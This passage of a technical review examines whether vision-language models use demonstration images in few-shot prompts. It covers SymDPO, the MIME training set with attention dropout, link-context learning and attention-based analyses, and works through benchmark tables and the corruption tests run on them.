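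Bunny scored 2.96 with both additions and 2.36 without the image comparison. The largest improvement was on questions that assume something false about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with ordinary DPO to 4.17. On another benchmark, AMBER, the share of objects in the images that the model mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4%, so it may invent fewer objects partly because it says less.

These tests have no demonstrations, so the improvement concerns only the query image. But the same problem applies to few-shot prompts. If the text is enough to rank the two answers, preference training doesn't push the model to use the demonstration images. Wang and colleagues mention in-context learning as a possible extension. One could adapt their remedy by swapping a demonstration image and keeping everything else the same, whereas SymDPO changes the answers.

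### How SymDPO builds a training example

Jia and colleagues start with images, questions and answers from VQAv2, GQA and ImageNet. They group the questions by type, such as yes/no, colour, quantity or "narrow" versus "wide". They then draw several demonstrations and a final question from one group. The demonstrations must contain at least two different answers, and at least one demonstration must have the same answer as the final question.

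This already makes an ordinary preference example, which the paper calls General DPO. The chosen answer is the correct one, and the rejected answer comes from the same group of questions but is not among the answers already shown.

SymDPO then replaces every demonstration answer with an unrelated string. The chosen answer is the symbol from the demonstration that matches the final question. The words "narrow", "wide", "rhondda" and "odwyer" come from the paper's example, but the streets in this table are only an illustration.

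| | Image | Original answer | Answer in SymDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | A narrow street | narrow | rhondda |
| Demonstration 2 | A wide street | wide | odwyer |
| Final question | Another narrow street | narrow | rhondda (chosen) |

The model may correctly identify the last street as narrow, but to answer "rhondda" it must also identify the street in the first demonstration as narrow.

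The rejected answer can be another symbol, such as "odwyer", or an ordinary answer to the same type of question. Jia and colleagues also varied whether the demonstrations kept their questions, and mixed five such configurations in the training set. They drew 10,000 examples at random from 872,000 and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, to improve them. Training took about an hour on eight GPUs.

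The choice of rejected answer determines whether a model can rank the pair from the text alone.

| Training data | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Text-only strategy that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| General DPO | narrow | An answer absent from the demonstrations | Prefer any answer that has already appeared |
| SymDPO with an ordinary word rejected | rhondda | wide | Prefer strange words, as in the demonstrations |
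| SymDPO with another demonstration's symbol rejected | rhondda | odwyer | None |

Only the last kind of pair forces the model to use the demonstration images. A pair that contrasts "rhondda" with "wide" rewards format matching, the behavior SymDPO is supposed to correct. The published comparisons use the mixture, so they don't show which configuration produced the gains.

The table also shows that General DPO is a weak baseline. It uses similar images and questions, but a model can rank its pairs by checking which answer already appears in the prompt.

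### The gains on captions and questions

Jia and colleagues trained two OpenFlamingo models and IDEFICS-9B, all from the generation that made little use of demonstration images. Besides General DPO, they compared SymDPO with Video DPO, which uses preferences about videos, and MIA-DPO, which is meant to reduce invented details in prompts with several images. These are the scores with four demonstrations, using CIDEr for COCO captions and accuracy for VQAv2:

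| Training | OpenFlamingo-3B: COCO / VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo-9B: COCO / VQAv2 | IDEFICS-9B: COCO / VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 / 45.7 | 89.0 / 54.8 | 93.0 / 55.4 |
| SymDPO | 87.4 / 46.2 | 93.8 / 56.8 | 96.5 / 56.1 |
| General DPO | 83.5 / 46.0 | 89.2 / 55.2 | 93.2 / 55.6 |
| Video DPO | 82.5 / 45.5 | 88.7 / 54.7 | 93.5 / 55.7 |
| MIA-DPO | 84.7 / 46.1 | 88.6 / 55.2 | 93.7 / 55.9 |

Across 4, 8 and 16 shots, SymDPO raised COCO scores by 1.5 to 8.2 points and VQAv2 accuracy by 0.5 to 2.0 points. It improved on the same model without SymDPO training in all 45 combinations of model, benchmark and number of shots, though the gains on questions were small. It was the best method in all but two combinations. The paper gives two scores for OpenFlamingo-3B on VQAv2 with four shots, 46.2 in one table and 45.8 in another, so the gain there is either 0.5 points or 0.1.

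None of this shows directly that the models use the demonstration images. VQAv2 questions can be answered without them, and dos Santos and colleagues found that few-shot captioning improved in models that still relied mainly on the demonstration text.

SymDPO could plausibly have the same effect, because every training example rewards the model for repeating a word from the demonstrations, even a nonsensical one. A model that becomes more willing to borrow wording will write captions closer in style to the human captions, which raises its CIDEr score. The comparison also starts at four shots, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would have appeared without demonstrations.

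Jia and colleagues argue that their model makes better use of well-chosen demonstrations, and test this with RICES, which retrieves demonstrations with similar images. On COCO, RICES helped the untrained OpenFlamingo-3B more than the trained one at four shots (7.8 points against 6.1), but helped the trained one more at 16 shots (13.4 against 9.2). On Flickr30K captions, it lowered the untrained model's score at every number of shots and raised the trained model's by 0.8 to 2.9 points. These results suggest that SymDPO changed how the model uses demonstrations, but they don't show that the change involves the images, because RICES also brings in more relevant captions.

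### Removing the images after training

Jia and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model uses the images. They replaced the demonstration images with blanks, or left them out, and compared OpenFlamingo with and without SymDPO training. The model without SymDPO did better with blank or missing images than with the real ones, while the SymDPO-trained model got significantly worse when the images were missing.

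This is the best evidence for SymDPO because it compares how much the same corruption hurts performance before and after training. The model lost nothing before training and a lot afterward, which fits the claim that SymDPO made it depend more on the images. The unfamiliar layout of a prompt without images is a less likely explanation than usual, because that layout didn't hurt the model before training. But training may have made the model more sensitive to it. Shuffling the images among the demonstrations would test this.

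The result is also notable because OpenFlamingo has the Flamingo mask, so anything it learns from a demonstration image has to pass through the text beside it. Since "Rhondda" carries no useful information on its own, it might be a convenient place to store a description of the picture, and training may teach the model to do that. Nobody has checked whether this happens inside the model.

### Symbols without preference training

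The idea of using arbitrary labels came from work on text-only models. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning four models of 8 to 540 billion parameters on 22 datasets, with about 30,000 arbitrary symbols in place of the natural labels. The models learned better from examples on new tasks, especially when the prompt had no instructions or meaningful labels. On some datasets they also regained the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had weakened.

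Jia and colleagues tried the same approach on OpenFlamingo-3B but trained it simply to produce the chosen symbol. This worked poorly, and captioning got worse. They think ordinary fine-tuning makes too little use of the information in a preference pair. Another possibility is that it pushes the model toward producing odd words in general, while DPO's reference model limits how far it drifts. A similar effect may explain why the best overall mixture was 70% symbolic and 30% ordinary preference data, although scores on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, were highest with symbolic data only.

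Ordinary fine-tuning with invented names did work in another setting. In *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples*, Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-VL on frames from videos that each follow one object. Each demonstration gives a frame, a name and the coordinates of a box around the object, and the model has to draw the box in another frame. In part of the data, they replaced category names with people's names, so that a jaguar became "John". The model then had to use the demonstrations to identify the object, because the name no longer described it.

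Each answer's score measured how much the predicted box overlapped the true one. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.8% before training, 31.0% after training with real names only, and 43.3% when the data also included the invented names. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 34.2%, 48.0% and 55.8%.

For the smaller model, most of this benefit came from long prompts. Two of the ten test settings, with four and eight demonstrations from the LaSOT tracking dataset, account for about two thirds of the difference between the two training sets. In those settings, the version trained on real names fell to 17.0% and 15.5%. PDM should need the demonstrations most, because its pictures contain 4.2 objects on average. On PDM, adding the invented names lowered the score by 2.3 points with one demonstration and raised it by 1.4 with two. The invented names may therefore have taught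 the smaller model to handle longer prompts more than to find the right object among several.

### Link-context learning

A year before SymDPO, Tai, Fan and colleagues (2023) worked on new links between images and labels in *Link-Context Learning for Multimodal LLMs*. In what they call link-context learning, the demonstrations establish a connection that the model must use in its answer. If an apple is labeled "orange" in the demonstrations, the model should label the next apple "orange" too.

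They trained Shikra, an open model, on prompts with images from two ImageNet classes, usually 16 images in all. They were more likely to choose a second class that was similar to the first, so that the model couldn't succeed with a crude comparison. The new names appear in the test set, ISEKAI, which has 40 categories. Many are imaginary, such as the "Cactihog", which is part cactus and part hedgehog. Image generators produced the pictures.

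Before training, Shikra scored 0% on ISEKAI with any number of demonstrations. When each imaginary category appeared with a similar real one, the best trained version reached 73%, compared with at most 50% for OpenFlamingo. When both categories were imaginary, the best score was 49%. If the prompt contains both names, choosing one at random would score about 50%, so this result is little evidence that the model learned from the images.

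Tai and colleagues also gradually replaced the demonstration labels with false ones in a test on ordinary ImageNet classes. The trained model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% when every label was false, while OpenFlamingo still got 38% right. The trained model therefore follows the labels it sees rather than names it had already learned. If the two classes exchanged names, the score of zero shows that it also uses the images, because it had to match every query image to the correct class to give it the swapped name. If the false names came from elsewhere, the correct name was no longer in the prompt, and a model that copied any label would also score zero.

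### Matching and copying

Even a model that uses the demonstration images in all these tasks could succeed simply by finding the demonstration image most like the query image and copying its label.

k* = the k for which similarity(query image, imageₖ) is greatest; answer = labelₖ*.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* lists matching among the shallow strategies that can produce apparent gains, along with copying and majority voting. Matching doesn't require a model to work out a rule, but "shallow" is a little harsh because the model has to look at the demonstration images, which OpenFlamingo usually didn't do.

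SymDPO's training examples suit this procedure well, because one demonstration always shares the query's answer. The paper's illustrations suit it too. In one, the demonstrations name a dog "Cheems" and a cat "Duanwu", and the query asks for the dog's name. The untrained model answered "Duanwu", apparently because that name was nearby in the text. The trained model answered "Cheems", but it only had to match the query picture to the earlier picture of the same pet. The procedure also suits the prompts given to the small networks that Huang and colleagues studied, which always contained an example of the query's class.

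Choosing the label of the most similar-looking demonstration doesn't always give the right answer. For example, the demonstrations might show a narrow canal labelled "rhondda" and a wide road labelled "odwyer", and the query a narrow road. The query looks more like the wide road, but the correct answer is "rhondda". To answer correctly, the model must compare the pictures by width rather than general appearance. But if the final question asks whether the road is narrow or wide, the model can learn from the text alone that width matters.

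Corrupting the images can't show whether a model is matching images or learning a rule. Blank or shuffled images leave it with nothing useful to match or learn from, so its accuracy falls either way. A task whose correct answer appears in none of the demonstrations can distinguish the two. In the earlier clock example, no demonstration has the answer 42, so a model that copies the label of the most similar clock will be wrong however accurately it perceives the images.

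SymDPO's published results include no test of this kind. Shabtay and colleagues group SymDPO with methods that are usually specific to a task or domain and don't produce a general ability, but they didn't test it on their own benchmarks. In their training set, MIME, no query reuses a demonstration's image or instance, which guards against the simplest form of matching.

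## Does training on rules that no text states make models depend on the images?

A model can succeed on SymDPO's training examples by finding the demonstration that looks most like the query and copying its symbol. Shabtay and colleagues tried to make that harder with MIME, a training set of few-shot puzzles whose rule isn't stated anywhere in the text. In its arithmetic puzzles, the right answer doesn't have to appear in any demonstration. They also ran the same corruption tests before and after training, which most earlier papers didn't do.

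### How MIME hides the rule

MIME has 23,578 instances. Each contains one to five demonstrations, made of an image and an answer, followed by a query image. Every instance has the same generic instruction, so the prompt never describes the rule. The puzzles come from five sources:

| Source | Instances | Demonstrations | What the rule concerns | Chance (%) | Text-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
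| Polygons | 5,000 | 2 to 4 | The number of sides | 7.1 | 23.0 |
| Bongard-style shapes | 5,000 | 2 or 4 | A property such as fill, size or rotation | 50.0 | 27.5 |
| ARC-style grids | 5,000 | 3 to 5 | How one coloured grid turns into another | 14.3 | 4.5 |
| Triangles | 5,000 | 2 to 4 | Arithmetic on the numbers at the corners | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| CLEVR scenes | 3,578 | 1, 2 or 4 | Counting and arithmetic with objects | 4.5 | 4.5 |

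In an invented example modeled on the triangle puzzles, each triangle has numbers at two corners, and the number at the third is hidden.

| | Visible numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 and 5 | 8 |
| Query | 6 and 4 | 10 (the training target) |

Without the pictures, the model has only the generic instruction and the numbers 4 and 8. It might guess 12 or 16, but nothing in the text suggests 10. With the pictures, the first triangle fits both addition and multiplication. The second rules out multiplication, so the hidden corner of the query is 6 + 4 = 10. To be sure of this, the model needs at least the second picture and its answer.

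Shabtay and colleagues designed MIME to have four properties. Only the image-answer pairs convey the rule, the instruction never states it, the model can't answer without the images, and no query reuses a demonstration's image or underlying instance. They found no violations of the last property in the whole set.

They tested whether the images were needed by giving only the text of the instances to Qwen3-8B, a language model without vision. They report that it stayed near chance on average, and the five scores in the table average 14.2%, against 16.1% for chance. But it scored about three times chance on polygons and two and a half times chance on triangles, so the text of these puzzles gives some information about the answers, perhaps because some answers are more common than others.

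The Bongard score, by contrast, is oddly low. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so 27.5% means that the model either often gave some other answer or was systematically wrong. If it was systematically wrong, a model trained on thousands of such puzzles could learn to reverse those answers and score well without looking at the images. A stricter check would be to fine-tune a text-only model on MIME and test it on new instances.

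These leaks matter less if the trained model turns out to need the images on other benchmarks, which the corruption tests address.

### Withholding the demonstration answers

The second part of the method, Demonstration Text Attention Dropout (DTAD), hides some of the answers during training. For each demonstration independently, DTAD withholds the answer with probability 0.5 and keeps the image. It does this either by putting a placeholder in place of the answer's tokens or by blocking attention to those tokens in every layer. The query stays complete, and the loss covers only its answer:

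L = −log p(query answer | all images, the demonstration answers that remain).

At test time, the model sees every demonstration answer as usual.

The argument for DTAD is that a demonstration without its answer can influence the prediction only through its image. A model that has learned to attend mostly to the answers gets nothing from such a demonstration, so minimizing the loss should teach it to use the images.

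However, an image without an answer usually can't show the rule. In the triangle example, suppose DTAD hides the 8. The model still sees 3 and 5, but the only complete pair is "2 and 2, answer 4", so the query answer could be 10 or 24. Hiding the 4 instead does no harm. With three demonstrations, DTAD hides all the answers one time in eight, and the model can then only guess from what it has learned about similar puzzles.

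Unlabelled images can still help in some puzzles. If a Bongard-style prompt contains filled and hollow shapes that are otherwise alike, the pictures alone suggest that fill matters, and one or two answers are enough to show which label means filled and which means hollow. DTAD leaves few answers in the prompt, so the model has to learn more from each remaining pair. This makes it harder for the model to rely on the list of answers, but doesn't force it to learn from images alone.

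### Gains on eleven tasks

Shabtay and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA for one pass over MIME, about 1,500 updates. They tested the models on five tasks from TrueMICL, five from VL-ICL Bench, and one from SEED-Bench-2 that gives two images with captions and asks about a third. The scores below compare the models before and after training on MIME without DTAD, using the generic instruction and averaging over one, two and four demonstrations.

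| Task | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (%) | Granite-Vision-4.1-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock math | 12.8 → 62.8 | 17.8 → 30.8 | 4.0 → 24.4 |
| Operator induction (TrueMICL) | 76.7 → 88.9 | 74.9 → 83.6 | 41.1 → 66.8 |
| Palindrome | 63.9 → 68.8 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Outlier detection | 95.8 → 97.3 | 92.6 → 99.6 | 53.4 → 99.0 |
| Character classification | 45.7 → 63.4 | 38.9 → 55.8 | 29.8 → 43.9 |
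| SEED-Bench-2 captions | 35.8 → 50.0 | 41.7 → 40.8 | 30.8 → 30.8 |
| Operator induction (VL-ICL) | 78.5 → 91.1 | 83.1 → 88.3 | 45.6 → 73.3 |
| Interleaved operator induction | 59.4 → 86.9 | 56.9 → 53.7 | 9.8 → 22.6 |
| TextOCR | 59.2 → 58.7 | 49.5 → 56.5 | 39.8 → 39.1 |
| Invented object names | 72.1 → 98.2 | 51.7 → 84.4 | 49.2 → 97.0 |
| Matching pairs of pictures | 85.8 → 85.3 | 54.7 → 60.8 | 50.0 → 53.4 |
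| Average | 62.3 → 77.4 | 57.2 → 65.3 | 37.7 → 55.7 |

The average gains are 15.1, 8.1 and 18.0 points. The result for invented names is the strongest evidence, because copying a name at random is right only about 50% of the time. Granite scored at that level before training and 97.0% afterward, which it couldn't have done without comparing the query image with the demonstration images.

Other results were weaker. Scores on matching barely improved, and Granite still scored close to chance. LLaVA-OneVision got slightly worse on palindromes, captions and interleaved arithmetic, where each number has its own picture. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 50 points on the clock puzzle, but the puzzle remained hard for the other two models.

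When the prompts used the tasks' own questions instead of the generic instruction, the average gains were 7.8, 9.7 and 31.6 points. Some of Granite's 31.6-point gain may come from matching the expected answer format. Before training, Granite scored 45.6% on VL-ICL Bench's operator induction with the generic instruction but 0.6% with the task's own question. Since it could do the arithmetic with the generic instruction, its answers to the task's own question probably weren't in the expected form.

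Under the generic instruction, DTAD hardly changed the three models' averages, which were 77.4%, 64.1% and 56.8% with it. Qwen3-VL-8B's average was the same with and without DTAD, but its score rose from 68.8% to 79.3% on palindromes and fell from 63.4% to 53.9% on character classification. With the tasks' own questions, all three models scored 1.3 to 4.9 points lower with DTAD than with plain MIME training.

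### What happens when the demonstrations are wrong

If the 8-billion-parameter model had only learned to answer in the right format, it should keep much of its gain when its demonstration images are in the wrong places. Shabtay and colleagues tested this on the five TrueMICL tasks with four demonstrations and the generic instruction. The scores here are calculated from their scores with intact demonstrations and the losses they reported.

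| Demonstrations | Untrained (%) | MIME (%) | Change (points) | MIME and DTAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.6 | 88.6 | +22.0 | 90.0 |
| Images shuffled | 36.1 | 36.6 | +0.5 | 40.7 |
| Answers shuffled | 35.7 | 36.3 | +0.6 | 39.3 |
| Removed | 32.4 | 25.7 | −6.7 | 30.1 |
| Taken from a different rule | 16.4 | 10.0 | −6.4 | 8.5 |

Training on MIME raised accuracy by 22.0 points with intact demonstrations and by half a point with shuffled images. So 21.5 points of the gain disappear when the pairing does:

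(88.6 − 36.6) − (66.6 − 36.1) = 52.0 − 30.5 = 21.5.

The five tasks have 450 test items in total. Even if the four accuracies were independent, the standard error of this figure would be at most about 5 points, so chance in the choice of test items can't explain it. The shuffle leaves the text unchanged, so a model that ignored the demonstration images could not produce this result. The pattern is similar with two demonstrations, where the gain is 17.0 points, of which 1.7 remain after the shuffle.

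A model that relies more on its demonstrations should also be misled more by shuffled pairs. Training could therefore have taught some format matching without changing the shuffled score, if the extra harm cancelled out the benefit. Blank images would help to separate the two effects, but Shabtay and colleagues didn't use them. The trained model still depends much more on correct pairs, but this possibility weakens the claim that almost none of its gain comes from anything else.

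Removing the demonstrations gives an even larger change. The trained model loses 62.9 points and the untrained one loses 34.2. This 28.7-point difference is larger than the whole gain from training, so the trained model does worse than the original without demonstrations. That is unsurprising, because MIME never trains it to answer without them, and there is little reason to expect a good guess on these tasks. Removing the demonstrations also removes their text, so this test is weaker evidence about the images.

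Demonstrations of a different rule lower the trained models' scores to 10.0% and 8.5%. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that the DTAD model follows the rule it is shown, even when that rule is wrong for the query. This looks right, since the model scores 21.6 points lower with wrong demonstrations than with no demonstrations. The plain MIME model drops by 15.7 points, almost the same as the untrained model's 16.0. The scores are so close to zero that they could not fall much further, but this test alone would not show that plain MIME training made the model follow demonstrations more closely.

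Better perception could also raise the loss from shuffling, but this explanation is unlikely here because Qwen3-VL-8B could already transcribe the clocks and the coloured numbers almost perfectly. The experiments that change the training data make it even less likely.

### Training with the rule stated, or without demonstrations

Two controls mentioned earlier test whether hiding the rule matters. One adds the rule to every MIME prompt. The other adds the rule and removes the demonstrations, so each prompt has only one image.

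| Training | TrueMICL, 2 shots (%) | TrueMICL, 4 shots (%) | Loss from shuffled answers at 4 shots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 66.6 | 30.9 |
| Rule stated | 69.6 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| Rule hidden | 74.5 | 88.6 | 52.3 |

Hiding the rule clearly helps, but Shabtay and colleagues go too far in calling it necessary. The model trained with the rule stated still gained 12.3 points at four shots, more than half the gain of the model trained with the rule hidden. It also became more dependent on the pairing than the untrained model. With shuffled answers it scored 36.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 35.7%, so its gain vanished too.

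Models seem to learn something from demonstrations even when a sentence in the prompt already gives the rule, and they learn more when the prompt doesn't state it. Examples may sometimes be easier to follow than an abstract description, particularly for a grid transformation. Checking the description against the examples could also teach the model how images relate to answers.

Training without demonstrations loses most of the benefit. Averaged over one, two and four shots, the single-image control scored 61.5% on the five TrueMICL tasks, compared with 59.0% for the untrained model and 76.2% for the MIME model. Practice with the query images therefore accounts for very little of MIME's average gain. On naming film characters, where the prompt assigns the new names, the control fell from 45.7% to 33.3%. The control beat MIME on palindromes, so few-shot training wasn't the best way to raise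 the score on that task at least.

### Retraining LLaVA-1.5

Few-shot puzzles might help simply because they contain several images. LLaVA-1.5-13B is useful for testing this because its original instruction tuning used single images. Shabtay and colleagues repeated that tuning, adding either MIME or the same amount of ordinary conversation about several images from the Mantis dataset. MIME made up only about 3% of the mixture.

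| TrueMICL task | Original (%) | With multi-image conversations (%) | With MIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock math | 5.3 | 5.7 | 31.7 |
| Operator induction | 5.0 | 9.0 | 37.3 |
| Palindrome | 25.7 | 30.3 | 25.3 |
| Outlier detection | 35.9 | 41.0 | 81.9 |
| Character classification | 22.6 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Average | 18.9 | 21.5 | 39.7 |

So exposure to several images is not enough. The conversations raised the average by 2.6 points, while MIME raised it by 20.8. MIME's gain came entirely from three of the five tasks. This fits the earlier results for MMICL, which mostly learned from its linked images to relate the pictures within a question.

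The comparison favors MIME a little more than it seems to. The multi-image version also dropped from 84.2 to 54.1 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, because it had started to answer "yes" too often. With MIME, the score stayed about the same, at 85.2. Given that drop, the control may be a bad mixture, and other multi-image data might have done better. The tables also contain no corruption test for LLaVA-1.5, so the argument that its gain depends on the demonstration images rests only on the nature of the tasks.

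### More attention to the images, but no more accuracy

Shabtay and colleagues also looked at where the trained models direct their attention. They define the visual share of an attention head, h, as

sₕ = A(images) / [A(images) + A(text)].

Here A(images) is the total attention that the query's text tokens pay to the demonstration image tokens, and A(text) is the total they pay to the demonstration text tokens:

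A(images) = Σ_q Σ_t a(h, q, t), with q over the query's text tokens and t over the demonstration image tokens.

The sum for A(text) is the same, with t over the demonstration text. They average the shares of all heads in a layer.

A higher visual share doesn't have to mean more attention to the images. Suppose 6% of a token's attention goes to the demonstration images, 18% to the demonstration text and the rest to other parts of the prompt. The visual share is 6/24, or 25%. If attention to the text then falls to 6% and attention to the images stays the same, the share rises to 50%. DTAD could plausibly reduce attention to the text, because it makes the answers unreliable during training.

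In the first 12 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, all the versions had similar shares. Plain MIME training raised the share by 6 to 9 percentage points in the middle 12 layers, but its effect in the last 12 varied a lot from task to task. DTAD raised the share above the untrained model's in each of the last 12 layers, and more evenly across tasks.

Yet DTAD and plain MIME training have the same average accuracy on the eleven tasks. Shuffling the images lowers accuracy by 49.3 points at four shots with DTAD, compared with 52.0 with plain MIME. The difference is too small to show that DTAD makes the model less dependent on the images, but there is no sign of the increase that the attention results would suggest.

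The version trained with the rule stated shows the opposite mismatch. Its visual share in the middle and late layers was lower than the untrained model's, but shuffling the answers hurt it more, by 42.8 points against 30.9. On these tasks, shuffling answers breaks the pairing between images and answers just as shuffling images does. The model therefore depended more on which answer came with each demonstration image, though it attended relatively less to the images. Visual share is evidently a poor measure of how much a model depends on the images.

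Another experiment partly addresses the concern about the denominator. Shabtay and colleagues blocked all attention to the demonstration text at test time and measured how much of the freed attention moved to the demonstration images. With four demonstrations, that share was 24.6% for the untrained model, 29.7% after MIME and 31.3% with DTAD. Somewhat more attention therefore moves to the images in the trained models when the text is unavailable. But more than two thirds of the freed attention goes elsewhere, and the difference between DTAD and plain MIME is smaller than the variation between tasks.

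There is also some reason to doubt that the important change happens in the late layers. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) added small LoRA adapters to different parts of Qwen2-VL-2B and trained each on few-shot classification with arbitrary labels. The task had four kinds of shape, so guessing would give 25%. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy was as follows:

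| Where the adapter was | Accuracy on shapes (%) | Accuracy on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 39 | 34 |
| Connector between vision and language | 91 | 69 |
| Early layers | 96 | 64 |
| Middle layers | 63 | 59 |
| Late layers | 8 | 23 |

Rostami concludes that the connector and the early and middle layers combine the images with their labels, while the late layers only turn the result into an answer. If that also holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, extra late-layer attention to the images may come after the model has already combined them with their labels.

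The evidence for this is inconclusive. The early-layer and late-layer adapters were similar in size, so capacity doesn't explain the difference. But the paper's equations use the arbitrary label as the training target, while its experimental details use the true class name. Training on true names could produce a score as low as 8% if the late adapter learned to write "circle" where the test expected a made-up label. A late adapter was still useful on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it reached 59% on the photographs, compared with 77% for the middle layers.

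### The benefit of DTAD may be tolerance of new prompts

DTAD has one clear advantage. Shabtay and colleagues compared four prompt formats but trained their models only on the conversation with the generic instruction, which most of their tests also use.

| Prompt format | Untrained (%) | MIME (%) | MIME and DTAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with instruction | 59.0 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Conversation, no instruction | 51.8 | 69.4 | 77.6 |
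| Single message, with instruction | 60.5 | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| Single message, no instruction | 44.8 | 62.4 | 72.7 |

In the three unfamiliar formats, accuracy fell by an average of 8.7 points after plain MIME training and 3.0 points with DTAD. Randomly missing answers probably stop the model from relying on one exact prompt arrangement. This is useful, but it isn't the benefit that the attention analysis was meant to show.

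MIME scores 10 to 18 points higher than the untrained model in every format, so practice with the test's layout doesn't fully explain the gain. The gain is smallest in the format where the untrained model scores highest.

### The comparison with larger models

With DTAD, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.1% on the five TrueMICL tasks, slightly above Claude Opus 5's 76.1%. The comparison changes when the clock puzzle is separated from the other four tasks.

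| Model | Clocks (%) | Mean of the other four (%) | All five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 12.8 | 70.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with MIME | 62.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with MIME and DTAD | 70.1 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 15.3 | 77.8 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.3 | 76.4 | 69.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.1 | 86.1 | 76.1 |

The small model's lead comes entirely from the clocks. Without them, Opus 5 is 6 points ahead. The generic instruction also matters a great deal, because the small model has trained on it and the large ones haven't. With the tasks' own questions, even the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B averages 76.8%, about as high as Opus 5 with the generic instruction. Shabtay and colleagues report no scores for the large models with those questions, so it isn't clear how much of their difficulty comes from the images and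 how much from the vague instruction.

Opus 5 is no longer the strongest model available. *MKA* (2026), a November benchmark of professional tasks, lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon as leading models, but no TrueMICL scores for them appear to be public. A weakness on clocks in one generation is not good evidence about the next, though a general difficulty with images was still common in recent open models. With 16 demonstrations, the six that Xue and colleagues tested scored 12 to 29 points lower with pictures than with words.

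### A general ability, or practice at similar puzzles?

Shabtay and colleagues describe the result as a general way of reading demonstrations. To rule out memorisation, they compared the training and test images with an image encoder. They scaled the distances so that new images from the same training source would score 0% and ordinary COCO photographs 100%:

scaled distance = (distance − distance to new images from the source) / (distance to photographs − distance to new images from the source).

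The tests they kept scored between 70% and 170%. Benchmarks based on CLEVR scored 8%, so they left those out.

Tasks can have similar rules even when their pictures differ. A triangle showing two numbers looks nothing like a clock pointing to two numbers, but both tasks depend on a hidden arithmetic rule. When Shabtay and colleagues removed one source at a time from plain MIME training, leaving out the triangles lowered TrueMICL accuracy by 10.2 points, while no other removal changed it by more than 2.6. The corruption tests show that the model still takes the particular rule from the demonstrations, but a learned bias toward arithmetic would make that rule much easier to find.

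A second group's results support the same conclusion. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a training set that turns ordinary questions into hidden rules. They collected images that share a question, such as what colour a bus is, replaced the question with a generic instruction, and swapped non-numerical answers for nonsense words. The model has to work out the original question from the examples. Other instances show pairs of images and ask whether both would have the same answer.

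Plain fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 49.7% to 60.1% on eight task sets from VL-ICL Bench and TrueMICL. Accuracy on matching pairs with four demonstrations rose from 53.4% to 85.3%, but accuracy on clocks fell from 43.6% to 40.2%. MIME, which has no paired-image instances, did little for matching but helped with clocks. The base models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but in both cases the model improved most on rules resembling those in its training data.

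Li and colleagues then trained the model to write out the rule before answering, first on correct worked reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. The average score rose to 72.3%, and the score on clocks reached 76.0%. As with transcription, writing down what the pictures show turns part of the problem into text, which may be why the clock score improved only at this stage. They tested the model only with intact demonstrations, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on the images.

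Training on one narrow task can transfer too. Rostami trained an adapter on arbitrary labels for simple shapes, then tested it on new labels for photographs and clothing. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 71% on photographs and 60% on clothing, where guessing would give 25%. InternVL3-2B scored 36% and 43%. The test tasks, like the training task, have four classes with made-up names, so the results show transfer to new pictures more than to new kinds of rule.

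Results with longer prompts suggest that MIME partly makes an existing ability easier to use. On the five TrueMICL tasks, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.6% with four demonstrations and 84.6% with 16. The MIME model rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, although it had never trained with more than five demonstrations in a prompt. The gap therefore narrowed from 22.0 to 11.7 points. The original model could learn most of these rules from images if it had enough examples, and training reduced the number it needed.

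There is little evidence yet about everyday use. MIME's training puzzles are all synthetic, and so are many of the tests. Scores on ordinary single-image benchmarks held steady, at 76.1% before training and 76.4% after, so the training did no obvious damage. Shabtay and colleagues also report small gains on text-only exams, such as a rise from 89.8% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But these problems make sense without demonstrations, so better scores don't show that the model learned more from its demonstrations.

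Apart from the LLaVA-1.5 experiment, all the training used small adapters on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the scores use three random seeds, which vary the demonstrations shown at test time but not the training run. Training runs may differ considerably, since removing CLEVR from the data lowered the score by 16.7 points with one version of DTAD and by 6.7 with the other. The before-and-after corruption results, which are the strongest evidence for MIME, come from one group's tests of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

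## Does shifting attention toward the images help?

DTAD raised the share of attention on the demonstration images, but Qwen3-VL-8B was no more accurate with it than with plain MIME training. Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and directly adjust how strongly its tokens attend to one another. If models underuse demonstration images only because they attend to them too little, this should be an easy fix. Published results conflict on whether it works.

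### How DARA scales the scores

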